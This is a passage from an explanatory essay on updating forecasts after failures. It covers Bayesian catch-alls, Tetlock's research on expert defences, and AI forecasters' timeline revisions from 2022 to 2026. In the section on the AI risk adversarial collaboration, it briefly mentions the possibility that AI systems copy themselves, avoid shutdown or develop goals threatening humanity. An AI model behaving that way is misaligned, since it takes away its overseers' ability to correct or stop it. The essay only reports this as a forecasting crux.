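So far, the forecaster has divided credence among a list of explanations, but the technology may have failed to arrive for a reason nobody had thought of. The forecaster can allow for this by giving some credence to a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is right.

Suppose the forecaster in the two-model example had given the catch-all a probability of 0.05 and divided the other 0.95 between the narrow and broad models in the same proportion as before. To update after the miss, the forecaster needs to know how probable the miss was if neither model is right, but there is no way to calculate this. The narrow model gives a figure because it describes how the technology develops, whereas the catch-all is only the claim that no model on the list is right. It covers some hypotheses on which arrival was certain and others on which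 it was impossible, and nobody can average over them without first listing and weighting them.

The credence in the catch-all falls from 0.05 to 0 if the missing probability is 0, and rises to 0.19 if it is 1. The credence in the broad model ends up between 0.51 and 0.64, but the odds between the broad and narrow models are 7 to 4 in every case. The evidence can therefore determine how two listed models compare even if it leaves their combined credence uncertain.

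The catch-all matters most when the result was very improbable under every listed model. If both models had given it a 1 per cent chance, credence in the catch-all would rise to 0.34 if the result's unknown probability under the catch-all were 0.1, and to 0.72 if it were 0.5. The forecaster can't say which probability is right, but has good reason in either case to look for a new explanation.

Some philosophers doubt that the catch-all makes sense as a hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that to understand "all the other ways the world might be", a person would have to grasp every possibility, including those they cannot yet describe. They accept a more modest version, which stands for a broad class of possibilities the person suspects they have left out. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that the argument against catch-alls fails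 and that ordinary Bayesian theory can treat a newly imagined possibility as a finer division of something already on the list. Even if de Canson is right, the forecaster still lacks a probability for the miss.

When a forecaster thinks of a new explanation, it needs a credence, and the credences of the others have to fall. Bayes' rule covers learning that something is true, but not thinking of something for the first time. For these cases, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule that keeps the old possibilities' credences in the same ratio but doesn't set the credence of the new one. Suppose that after the failed forecast, the forecaster thinks of a third model, in which arrival depends on a new material, and gives it 0.3. The remaining 0.7 is divided in the existing ratio of 7 to 4, which leaves about 0.45 for the broad model and 0.25 for the narrow one.

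Keeping the ratio is reasonable when the new idea doesn't affect how the old ones compare, but it often does. Suppose the forecaster instead realises that a permit delay could have held the technology up whichever model is right, and thinks there was an even chance of such a delay. The chance of a miss is now 0.55 on the narrow model and 0.85 on the broad one, instead of 0.1 and 0.7. Recalculating from the original credence of 0.2 in the broad model now gives only 0.28. Most of the earlier rise to 0.64 happened because the forecaster had not thought of permits. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, physicists before Einstein had views on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and becoming aware of special relativity rightly changed how likely they thought each answer was.

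A defender of the rule could retreat to a weaker one, which keeps the old credences only on the supposition that the new possibility is false. The philosopher Anna Mahtani has a counterexample to this too, which Steele and Stefánsson discuss. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side, and you give Stonehenge a credence of, say, 0.1. The coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.4. Supposing that Stonehenge does not come up, the credence in the lion is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, but the weaker rule requires 0.5. The original rule also fails, because it requires heads to have the same credence as both tails and the lion, which is possible only if Stonehenge gets none.

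Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule says which credences should stay fixed when a new possibility comes to mind. They leave open whether the weaker rule might hold when the new possibility, such as a new fundamental theory, is incompatible with all the old ones. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction rescues the version of the ratio rule she examines. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) hopes to make progress by separating two steps, revising the list of possibilities and then extending credences to the new ones. He thinks Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first step before we can state a rule for the second.

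When a new explanation appears, forecasters should recheck old evidence by re-estimating how probable each past result was under each model. Rescaling the old credences instead is safe only if those probabilities have not changed.

Forecasters can also expect to have left something out without knowing what it is. Steele and Stefánsson regard radical technological change as a prime example, and suggest judging whether to expect an omission by looking at similar situations in which people later discovered that they had overlooked something important. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their own theory to include beliefs about how likely such discoveries are. In principle, forecasters could estimate a base rate by counting how often what happened was missing from old lists of forecasts. Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts cannot provide one, because they did not count the technologies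 that all their sources had missed.

### Testing a series of revisions

An outsider often cannot tell whether a particular revision was right, because that depends on what the forecaster knew. But *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test for a series of revisions that uses only the credences. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so uncertainty is greatest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For anyone who starts with the right probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

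The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence moves from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Under Bayes' rule, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. For a single update, this is the law of total variance again. In the two-model example, uncertainty about which model is right starts at 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and falls on average to 0.106, a drop of 0.054. The squared change in credence also averages 0.054.

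When a question is settled, uncertainty falls to zero, so expected movement over the whole series equals the uncertainty at the start. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. The starting credence is 1/4 and the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to 0 and total movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16.

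Now take a forecaster whose credence that a direct air capture plant will beat $100 a tonne before 2035 goes from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and then to 0 when the deadline passes. The movement is

0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.58

Movement of 0.58 is 3.6 times the starting uncertainty of 0.16. The forecaster may have overreacted to the news, but it could also be bad luck. Movement is never negative and must average 0.16 if the updating is correct, so a correct updater could reach 0.58 in as many as 28 per cent of such series. That limit falls to 5 per cent only when movement reaches 3.2. These limits are cautious, and Augenblick and Rabin derive tighter ones for some cases, but a single series is rarely conclusive. Too little movement is even harder to establish, because correct updating can produce very little. Suppose a technology has an even chance of arriving before a distant deadline,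 with a small chance of arriving in each month. If it never arrives, a correct forecaster will raise the credence in "no arrival" all the way to 1, but in steps so tiny that total movement stays small.

The test becomes useful when it combines many series. In a 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20 per cent. Random errors in reporting credences would produce excess movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this much. People who moved too much in one half of the year also tended to do so in the other, which points to a lasting habit. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so forecasters with more at stake might do better. In prices on a large betting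 market, movement came much closer to equalling the reduction in uncertainty. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that movement in a national survey of wage expectations was about five times the reduction in uncertainty.

Excess movement does not reveal which mistake a forecaster is making. Augenblick and Rabin describe four errors, each of which gives too much or too little weight to either the starting odds or the new evidence. In the two-model example, squaring a number exaggerates it and taking its square root plays it down:

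| How the forecaster updates | Broad model after a miss | Broad model after an arrival | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 64% | 8% | Correct |
| Exaggerates the evidence | 92% | 3% | Too much |
| Plays down the evidence | 40% | 13% | Too little |
| Plays down the starting odds | 78% | 14% | Too much |
| Exaggerates the starting odds | 30% | 2% | Too little |

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If technology forecasters are similar, they will revise their views too much in response to each week's news and too little after a clear miss. These errors could partly cancel out in a test of the whole series of forecasts.

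A well-calibrated forecaster can fail the test. Someone who forgets all earlier evidence and responds correctly to the latest piece will change their credences far too much, yet events will still happen about as often as those credences imply. Passing doesn't show that a forecaster is right either, because a forecaster can pass while overlooking some of the evidence or updating in a way that would suit a different world. The test also assumes a fixed list of possibilities, so a forecaster who has just thought of permit delays may show excess movement without having misused any evidence.

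Forecasters often publish only a central date, and the test cannot be applied to a series of central dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be the likely result of correct updating under some circumstances. In the two-model example, correct updating moves the mean arrival date from 4.5 to 14.7 years after the start if nothing arrives. To judge such a change, a reader also needs the variance, because under correct updating the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected reduction in variance. So when a group such as the AI Futures Project moves its central date by several years, the size of the move alone does not show whether it updated well.

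## How experts defend forecasts that failed

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed forecast should change a view. The psychologist Philip Tetlock set out to measure how much experts change theirs. In the 1980s he had watched American political advisers explain away wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. Tetlock recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) that conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent, liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and neither side changed its view when events contradicted it. He began asking specialists to commit to forecasts so that he could follow up with them once the outcomes were known.

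### Forecasts for three countries

*Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) reports two studies of professional observers of world politics. For Study 2, Tetlock collected forecasts from 38 specialists on the Soviet Union in 1988, 26 on South Africa in 1989 and 29 on Canada in 1992. The Soviet specialists judged, for example, whether the Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. The main issue for South Africa was whether white minority rule would last, and for Canada whether Quebec would leave. Tetlock interviewed the specialists again after the forecast period.

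Most of the experts who had been wrong had not seriously changed their beliefs. Many argued that they had almost been right. Tetlock's follow-up, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, examined how well such arguments help experts stay confident. Mistaken experts who defended their forecasts strongly tended to stay as confident as before, while those who offered little defence became less confident. The experts who had been surest of their forecasts defended them the most.

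Tetlock found that experts who preferred closure and simplicity were more likely to claim that a failed forecast had almost come true. He measured this cognitive style in two ways. A questionnaire asked the experts whether they agreed with statements such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". This tested their need for closure, the wish to settle on an explanation quickly and keep it. He also asked them whether the twentieth century had to be so violent, and two coders rated how far each answer recognised and reconciled opposing causes. The two measures gave similar results, so he combined them.

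This alone does not show bias. An expert with good reasons for a theory will be more confident in it and have better arguments when a forecast fails. Study 1 makes that explanation less convincing. Tetlock asked experts about moments when history might have gone differently, such as whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if it had kept bombing British airfields. Experts whose theories implied that Hitler's defeat was inevitable tended to reject such possibilities, and those with a high need for closure again did so most. So the experts who most readily defended a failed forecast by saying "it almost happened" were also the least willing to accept that argument when it challenged their view of the past.

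The samples were small, and the specialists on each country were all reacting to the same events, so in that sense Study 2 covers three outcomes rather than 93.

### Four defences

Experts can defend almost any failed forecast by saying that background conditions changed, that the event almost happened, that it will still happen, or that forecasting proves nothing. Tetlock did not treat every defence as an excuse, because any of them could be correct in a particular case.

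**Background conditions changed.** A specialist who expected minority rule to last in South Africa could say that the forecast assumed the Cold War would continue. The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe weakened the government's case for excluding the African National Congress, which had Soviet support. This is a legitimate defence of the forecast "if the Cold War continues, minority rule will last", because the condition was not met. It does not justify an unconditional forecast of 90 per cent, because a specialist who gives that forecast has already put the combined chance of all the shocks that could end minority rule at 10 per cent at most.

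When experts blame a failed forecast on an unexpected shock, one can check whether the original forecast was conditional on no such shock and count how often comparable shocks occur. If a shock large enough to overturn such a forecast occurs in one five-year period out of three, a probability of 90 per cent was too high, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular shock.

**It almost happened.** Soviet specialists who had predicted a more authoritarian Communist Party said that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Anyone who had forecast that Quebec would leave Canada could say the same of the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by 49.4 to 50.6 per cent.

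A near miss can be real evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to two models of Quebec politics, one of which makes a vote to leave likely:

| Result | Chance on the "leave" model | Chance on the rival model | Credence in the "leave" model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to leave | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Narrow vote to stay | 15% | 20% | 43% |
| Clear vote to stay | 5% | 70% | 7% |

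On these numbers, a forecaster who knew only that Quebec had stayed would lower their credence in the "leave" model from 50 to 18 per cent. A forecaster who also knew that the vote was close would still lower it, but only to 43 per cent.

Experts who say a forecast almost came true have a stronger defence when something measures how close the event came. A referendum has a vote count, but the claim that the Soviet coup nearly succeeded depends on imagining what would have happened next. The plotters gave up within three days, and for the forecast to come true they would also have had to hold on to power. The defence is also more credible if the expert makes the same allowance for opponents. Few of the experts Tetlock studied did, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book on nearly twenty years of expert forecasts.

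**It will still happen.** After the 1995 vote, a forecaster could say that Quebec's departure was only postponed. This defence is reasonable if the original forecast gave later dates a substantial chance. In the two-model example, the chance of arrival in the next five years was still 52 per cent after the miss, although the narrow model lost more than half its credence.

Intermediate steps that happened on schedule are evidence that the predicted outcome is only delayed. If companies are building air-capture plants at the expected rate and their costs are falling, a missed target of $100 a tonne may mean only that the forecast was a few years early. The forecaster should also be willing to give a new date and a probability, because no result could disprove a forecast that something will happen "eventually". Some of Tetlock's experts argued that his questions covered too short a period to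 reveal the irreversible trends they could see. As Collins points out, these experts had very different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the trends.

**Forecasting proves nothing.** Experts who began the research confident in their abilities sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end. This defence was reasonable when the outcome depended on accidents or the expert had stated only modest confidence, since forecasts made at 70 per cent should fail three times in ten. But an expert who believes that politics is unpredictable should have given a probability close to the base rate. An expert who gave 90 per cent and then uses this defence concedes that the forecast was overconfident.

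An expert who sincerely believes that forecasting results are luck would say so after a success too, so one test of the defence is what the expert said about forecasts that came true. As a general claim about politics, the defence conflicts with Tetlock's data. People who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and on subjects outside their field, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*. If results were pure luck, the same people would not keep doing well.

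The book adds three more defences: the test was flawed, the mistake was the right one to make, and the forecaster was unlucky. The "right mistake" defence confuses a forecast with a decision. An adviser may have good reason to prepare for an invasion that has a 10 per cent chance of happening, but that is no reason to report the chance as 60 per cent. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this defence and for near misses. Credit for near misses helped the least accurate group of experts, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between them and the more accurate experts.

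### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock called that group hedgehogs in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, reissued 2017), taking the name from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many little things, distrust grand theories and combine ideas that may conflict. Most people fall somewhere between the two. Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

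To test whether experts changed their minds as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, Tetlock asked each of them for three judgments before the outcome was known: how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely the event was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Under Bayes' rule, these judgments determine how confident the expert should be after either result. Once the outcome was known, he asked the experts again how confident they were and compared the actual change with the prescribed one. Collins notes that few experts considered rival views without prompting, and that they usually gave odds as though their own view were certainly right.

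When their forecasts failed, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by about 19 per cent. Some hedgehogs became more confident. LeCompte reports that when their forecasts succeeded, foxes changed their beliefs by 60 per cent of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 80 per cent.

The difference between a hedgehog's two percentages matters more than either one alone. Suppose an expert has a credence of 0.8 in their own view, which gives an event an 80 per cent chance, while the rival view gives it 40 per cent. The table applies Tetlock's averages to this case. The last column shows how the expert's credence would change on average if the rival view were true, so that the event happened 40 per cent of the time.

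| How the expert updates | Credence after a success | Credence after a failure | Average change if the rival view is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.89 | 0.57 | −0.10 |
| Typical fox | 0.85 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Typical hedgehog | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The fox learns too slowly but in the right direction. The hedgehog fails more often than it succeeds but responds more strongly to successes, and the two effects cancel out. In this example, a hedgehog with the wrong view therefore learns nothing, on average, from the first forecast.

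Hedgehogs defended their resistance by arguing that evidence against established knowledge deserves extra scrutiny. But the starting credence in Bayes' rule already reflects established knowledge, so discounting the evidence for the same reason counts that knowledge twice. Extra scrutiny would make sense if the evidence might be unreliable. Hedgehogs should then have responded more to good evidence than to bad, but Tetlock found them less sensitive than foxes to the quality of evidence that challenged their beliefs.

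Near misses could justify part of the shortfall, because the prescribed amount is the same whether a forecast failed narrowly or completely. But they are a weak excuse for experts who reject the same defense from their rivals. The experts were also answering a survey with little at stake, and might have thought harder about forecasts that affected their careers.

Hedgehogs' forecasts were more accurate when averaged, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out, and this average was about as accurate as the foxes'. However, Tetlock's scenario exercises, in which experts imagined many possible futures, confused foxes more than hedgehogs.

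### Misremembered forecasts

Experts can also avoid changing their views by misremembering their forecasts. Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they really had. They also remembered their rivals' forecasts as less accurate than they were. Both errors are forms of hindsight bias, which was stronger in hedgehogs.

In the example above, the expert's own view gave failure a 20 per cent chance. If the expert later remembers this as 50 per cent, the failure no longer seems surprising. The expert's credence should fall from 0.8 to 0.57, but applying Bayes' rule correctly to the false memory lowers it only to 0.77, almost exactly where the typical hedgehog ends up. Because the expert may feel open-minded throughout, a written record of the original numbers helps more than a resolution to be honest.

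### When prophecy fails

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a failed prediction in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and predicted a catastrophic flood for 21 December 1954. Her followers expected flying saucers to rescue them. According to the book, when neither came, believers who had waited together became more committed and began seeking converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people change their beliefs or behaviour to relieve the discomfort of contradiction.

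In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed archives to challenge this account. He argues that the group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due, and that Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. He also found that the researchers had interfered with the group, including by inventing psychic messages. If Kelly is right, the case does not show that a failed prophecy strengthens belief, and the researchers may have caused even the parts of the story that did happen.

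Other studies support the more modest claim that people can keep a belief after its predictions fail. *Prophecy Fails Again* (Hardyck and Braden, 1962) describes a religious group that spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. Its members kept their faith but did not try to win converts. Tetlock's evidence also doesn't depend on Festinger's, because Tetlock recorded the forecasts beforehand and did not join the experts' discussions. The general theory of cognitive dissonance has to rest on the laboratory experiments that followed Festinger's study.

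### Overreacting to a miss

Abandoning a view as soon as one forecast fails can be just as mistaken as making these defences, and people who know about the defences may be tempted to do it. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 in a model that gave an event an 80 per cent chance, and the only rival model gave it 40 per cent. If the event does not happen, the credence should fall to 0.75. A second, independent failure of the same kind would bring it down to 0.5.

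Tetlock's experts changed their views too little, whereas the tournament volunteers studied by Augenblick and Rabin changed their forecasts too much. Both findings can be true, because Tetlock measured how experts responded after a forecast had failed, while the volunteers were mostly reacting to news when their questions were still open. This would fit the finding by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

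In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues (2020) studied how forecasters updated their predictions, using more than 400,000 forecasts on nearly 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to make rare, large revisions or to confirm their first answer.

The forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and left less to correct, so the small revisions did not necessarily make them accurate. The frequent updaters looked at more information, knew more about the subjects and were more open-minded. A forecaster who starts with a poor estimate and learns something decisive should make the whole change at once, because ten small steps would leave the forecast wrong for longer. Tournament questions also come with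 a steady flow of news and usually close within months. A forecaster predicting a technology twenty years ahead may go a long time without an informative result, and then have good reason to make one large revision.

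## How AI forecasters revised their views, 2022 to 2026

AI forecasters get useful feedback on their predictions more often than most technology forecasters do. From 2022, several groups published probabilities for AI progress and saw many of the outcomes within three or four years.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

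The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
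| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results largely reflect the same advances in large language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Raising the odds on the experts' view of AI about threefold is therefore easier to defend than raising them about 65-fold, which is what Bayes' rule would give if the results were independent.

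Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts are therefore a reason to listen to AI experts about AI, but not to expect every technology to move faster than superforecasters think.

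On questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that don't happen, which were the subject of many questions. Suppose 20 questions each concern an independent event with a 5 per cent chance. There is a 36 per cent chance that none happens, in which case a rule that always answers "no" gets a perfect Brier score and beats a forecaster who correctly answered 5 per cent every time. The forecasters' failure to beat the simple rules justifies using those rules as a baseline, but it doesn't show that judgment is useless when trends break.

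The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than the no-change rule, but not that they were more accurate than trend extrapolation.

The institute also tested whether accurate short-run forecasters held distinctive views about long-run risk, and found that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This weakens the case for dismissing the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because they misjudged the Olympiad, as well as the case for trusting those estimates because superforecasters have good records. It does not show that the estimates are equally sound. The 38 questions covered only three years, and a longer test may find a connection. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.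 One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### An attempt to settle the disagreement about risk

The tournament had revealed large disagreements about AI risk, so Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute arranged an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Their report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes eight weeks of work by 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts.

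Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

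The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. In many cases, the debate had little to do with even these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk began to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. To move from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need to see evidence that is about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

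The groups also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views. In one example from the report, a concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance that the answer to a crux will be yes. The estimate falls to 6.2 per cent if the answer is yes and rises to 29.7 per cent if it is no.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The team expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between a concerned participant and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many ordinary AI capabilities seemed to be a weak crux, so the fact that superforecasters underestimated AI's mathematical ability need not change the sceptics' view of risk much.

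Most of the disagreement concerned what happens after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The groups' median probabilities for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30 and 40 per cent.

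The 22 participants hardly changed their views, even though they mostly understood each other's arguments, according to follow-up surveys. They were chosen because they disagreed, so this result does not show how persuadable forecasters are in general.

### *AI 2027* and the longer estimates

The AI Futures Project has published a longer series of revisions. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a scenario in which AI systems nearly automate coding by early 2027. They then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives within about a year.

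When the *AI 2027* project began, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, and because rewriting the scenario would have been a lot of work. Other members had later medians. Readers often took 2027 as the forecasters' central estimate, but Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

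The mode of a distribution with a long late tail can easily come before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 8 per cent to 2026, 18 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 12 per cent to 2029, with smaller probabilities for each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50 per cent.

The group's later forecasts used two milestones. An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI. The forecasts changed four times:

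| Revision | Forecast | New evidence | Changed model | Changed definition or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Not the main reason given | Smaller research speed-ups before full automation | Slightly easier coding milestone |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Time horizons of newer systems | Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon required | METR's new set of tasks |
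| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Estimates of coding speed-up, company revenue | Two more forecasting methods | Forecasts now assume no deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic | Filtered model and simple extrapolations | New headline milestone |

The December revision came mostly from a change of model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because in the new model AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. For example, if full automation would take six years without AI's help, it would take three if AI doubled the average pace of research, but five if AI raised it by only 20 per cent.

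The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's forecast did. Eli Lifland, who worked on both models, had already put his median for the old coding milestone in 2030, compared with the old model's December 2028, because he suspected the model contained errors he had not found. Kokotajlo told a reader that his own date had moved from 2027 to 2029. He still thought the scenario's sequence of events was broadly right but would take about two years longer. This is an acceptable form of the "it will still happen" defence because he gave a new date and has continued to revise it in public.

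### Later dates while benchmarks rise

Forecasters were moving their dates later while AI systems were improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, using data from 2023 onwards. A later date can still be correct if the forecaster had expected the measures to rise even faster.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. Instead, the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of roughly every 210 days but without any very large jumps.

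Suppose a forecaster in this position considers three possible rates of progress:

| Rate of progress | Starting credence | Chance of AGI by 2030 at this rate | Chance of the observed results | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 30% | 95% | 10% | 8% |
| Somewhat above historical | 40% | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Historical | 30% | 20% | 30% | 25% |

The results lower the forecaster's credence in the very fast rate much more than their credence in the historical rate. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 therefore falls from 55 to 46 per cent, which moves the median past the end of 2030.

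Forecasters can also move their dates later because they have become less sure that benchmark scores carry over to real work, or because they have adopted a harder definition of the milestone. These reasons are legitimate if forecasters state them and apply them to every later result.

Old benchmark forecasts help to expose inconsistent revisions. If scores came in above a forecaster's own median, disappointing scores cannot explain a later date, and the forecaster needs a different reason. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would be in that position. More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly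 too optimistic.

Forecasters can also test their estimates before the results arrive by stating how strong and weak scores would each change their estimated chance of AGI by 2030. If both would lower it, their current estimate is too high.

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened. They calculated the pace of progress on each measure, with 100 per cent matching the scenario's pace, and combined the results into an overall figure of about 65 per cent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. At 65 per cent, the scenario's rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further unless AI sped up the research.

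The overall figure depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator. By August 2026, with newer data, the group's range was 70 to 90 per cent.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI's speed-up of software research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17 per cent of the predicted amount. A member of the group replied that leading AI companies' revenue, which was 80 per cent of the predicted level in the original grading, had since exceeded that level. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but it is an indirect measure of how much AI speeds up research. The group later added that part of the shortfall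 arose because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start.

Forecasters also assigned these grades themselves, but their published criteria let others recalculate the results. The forecasters reported clear misses: public concern about AI had not grown as predicted on the survey they had chosen, and China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

### Shorter estimates in April and August 2026

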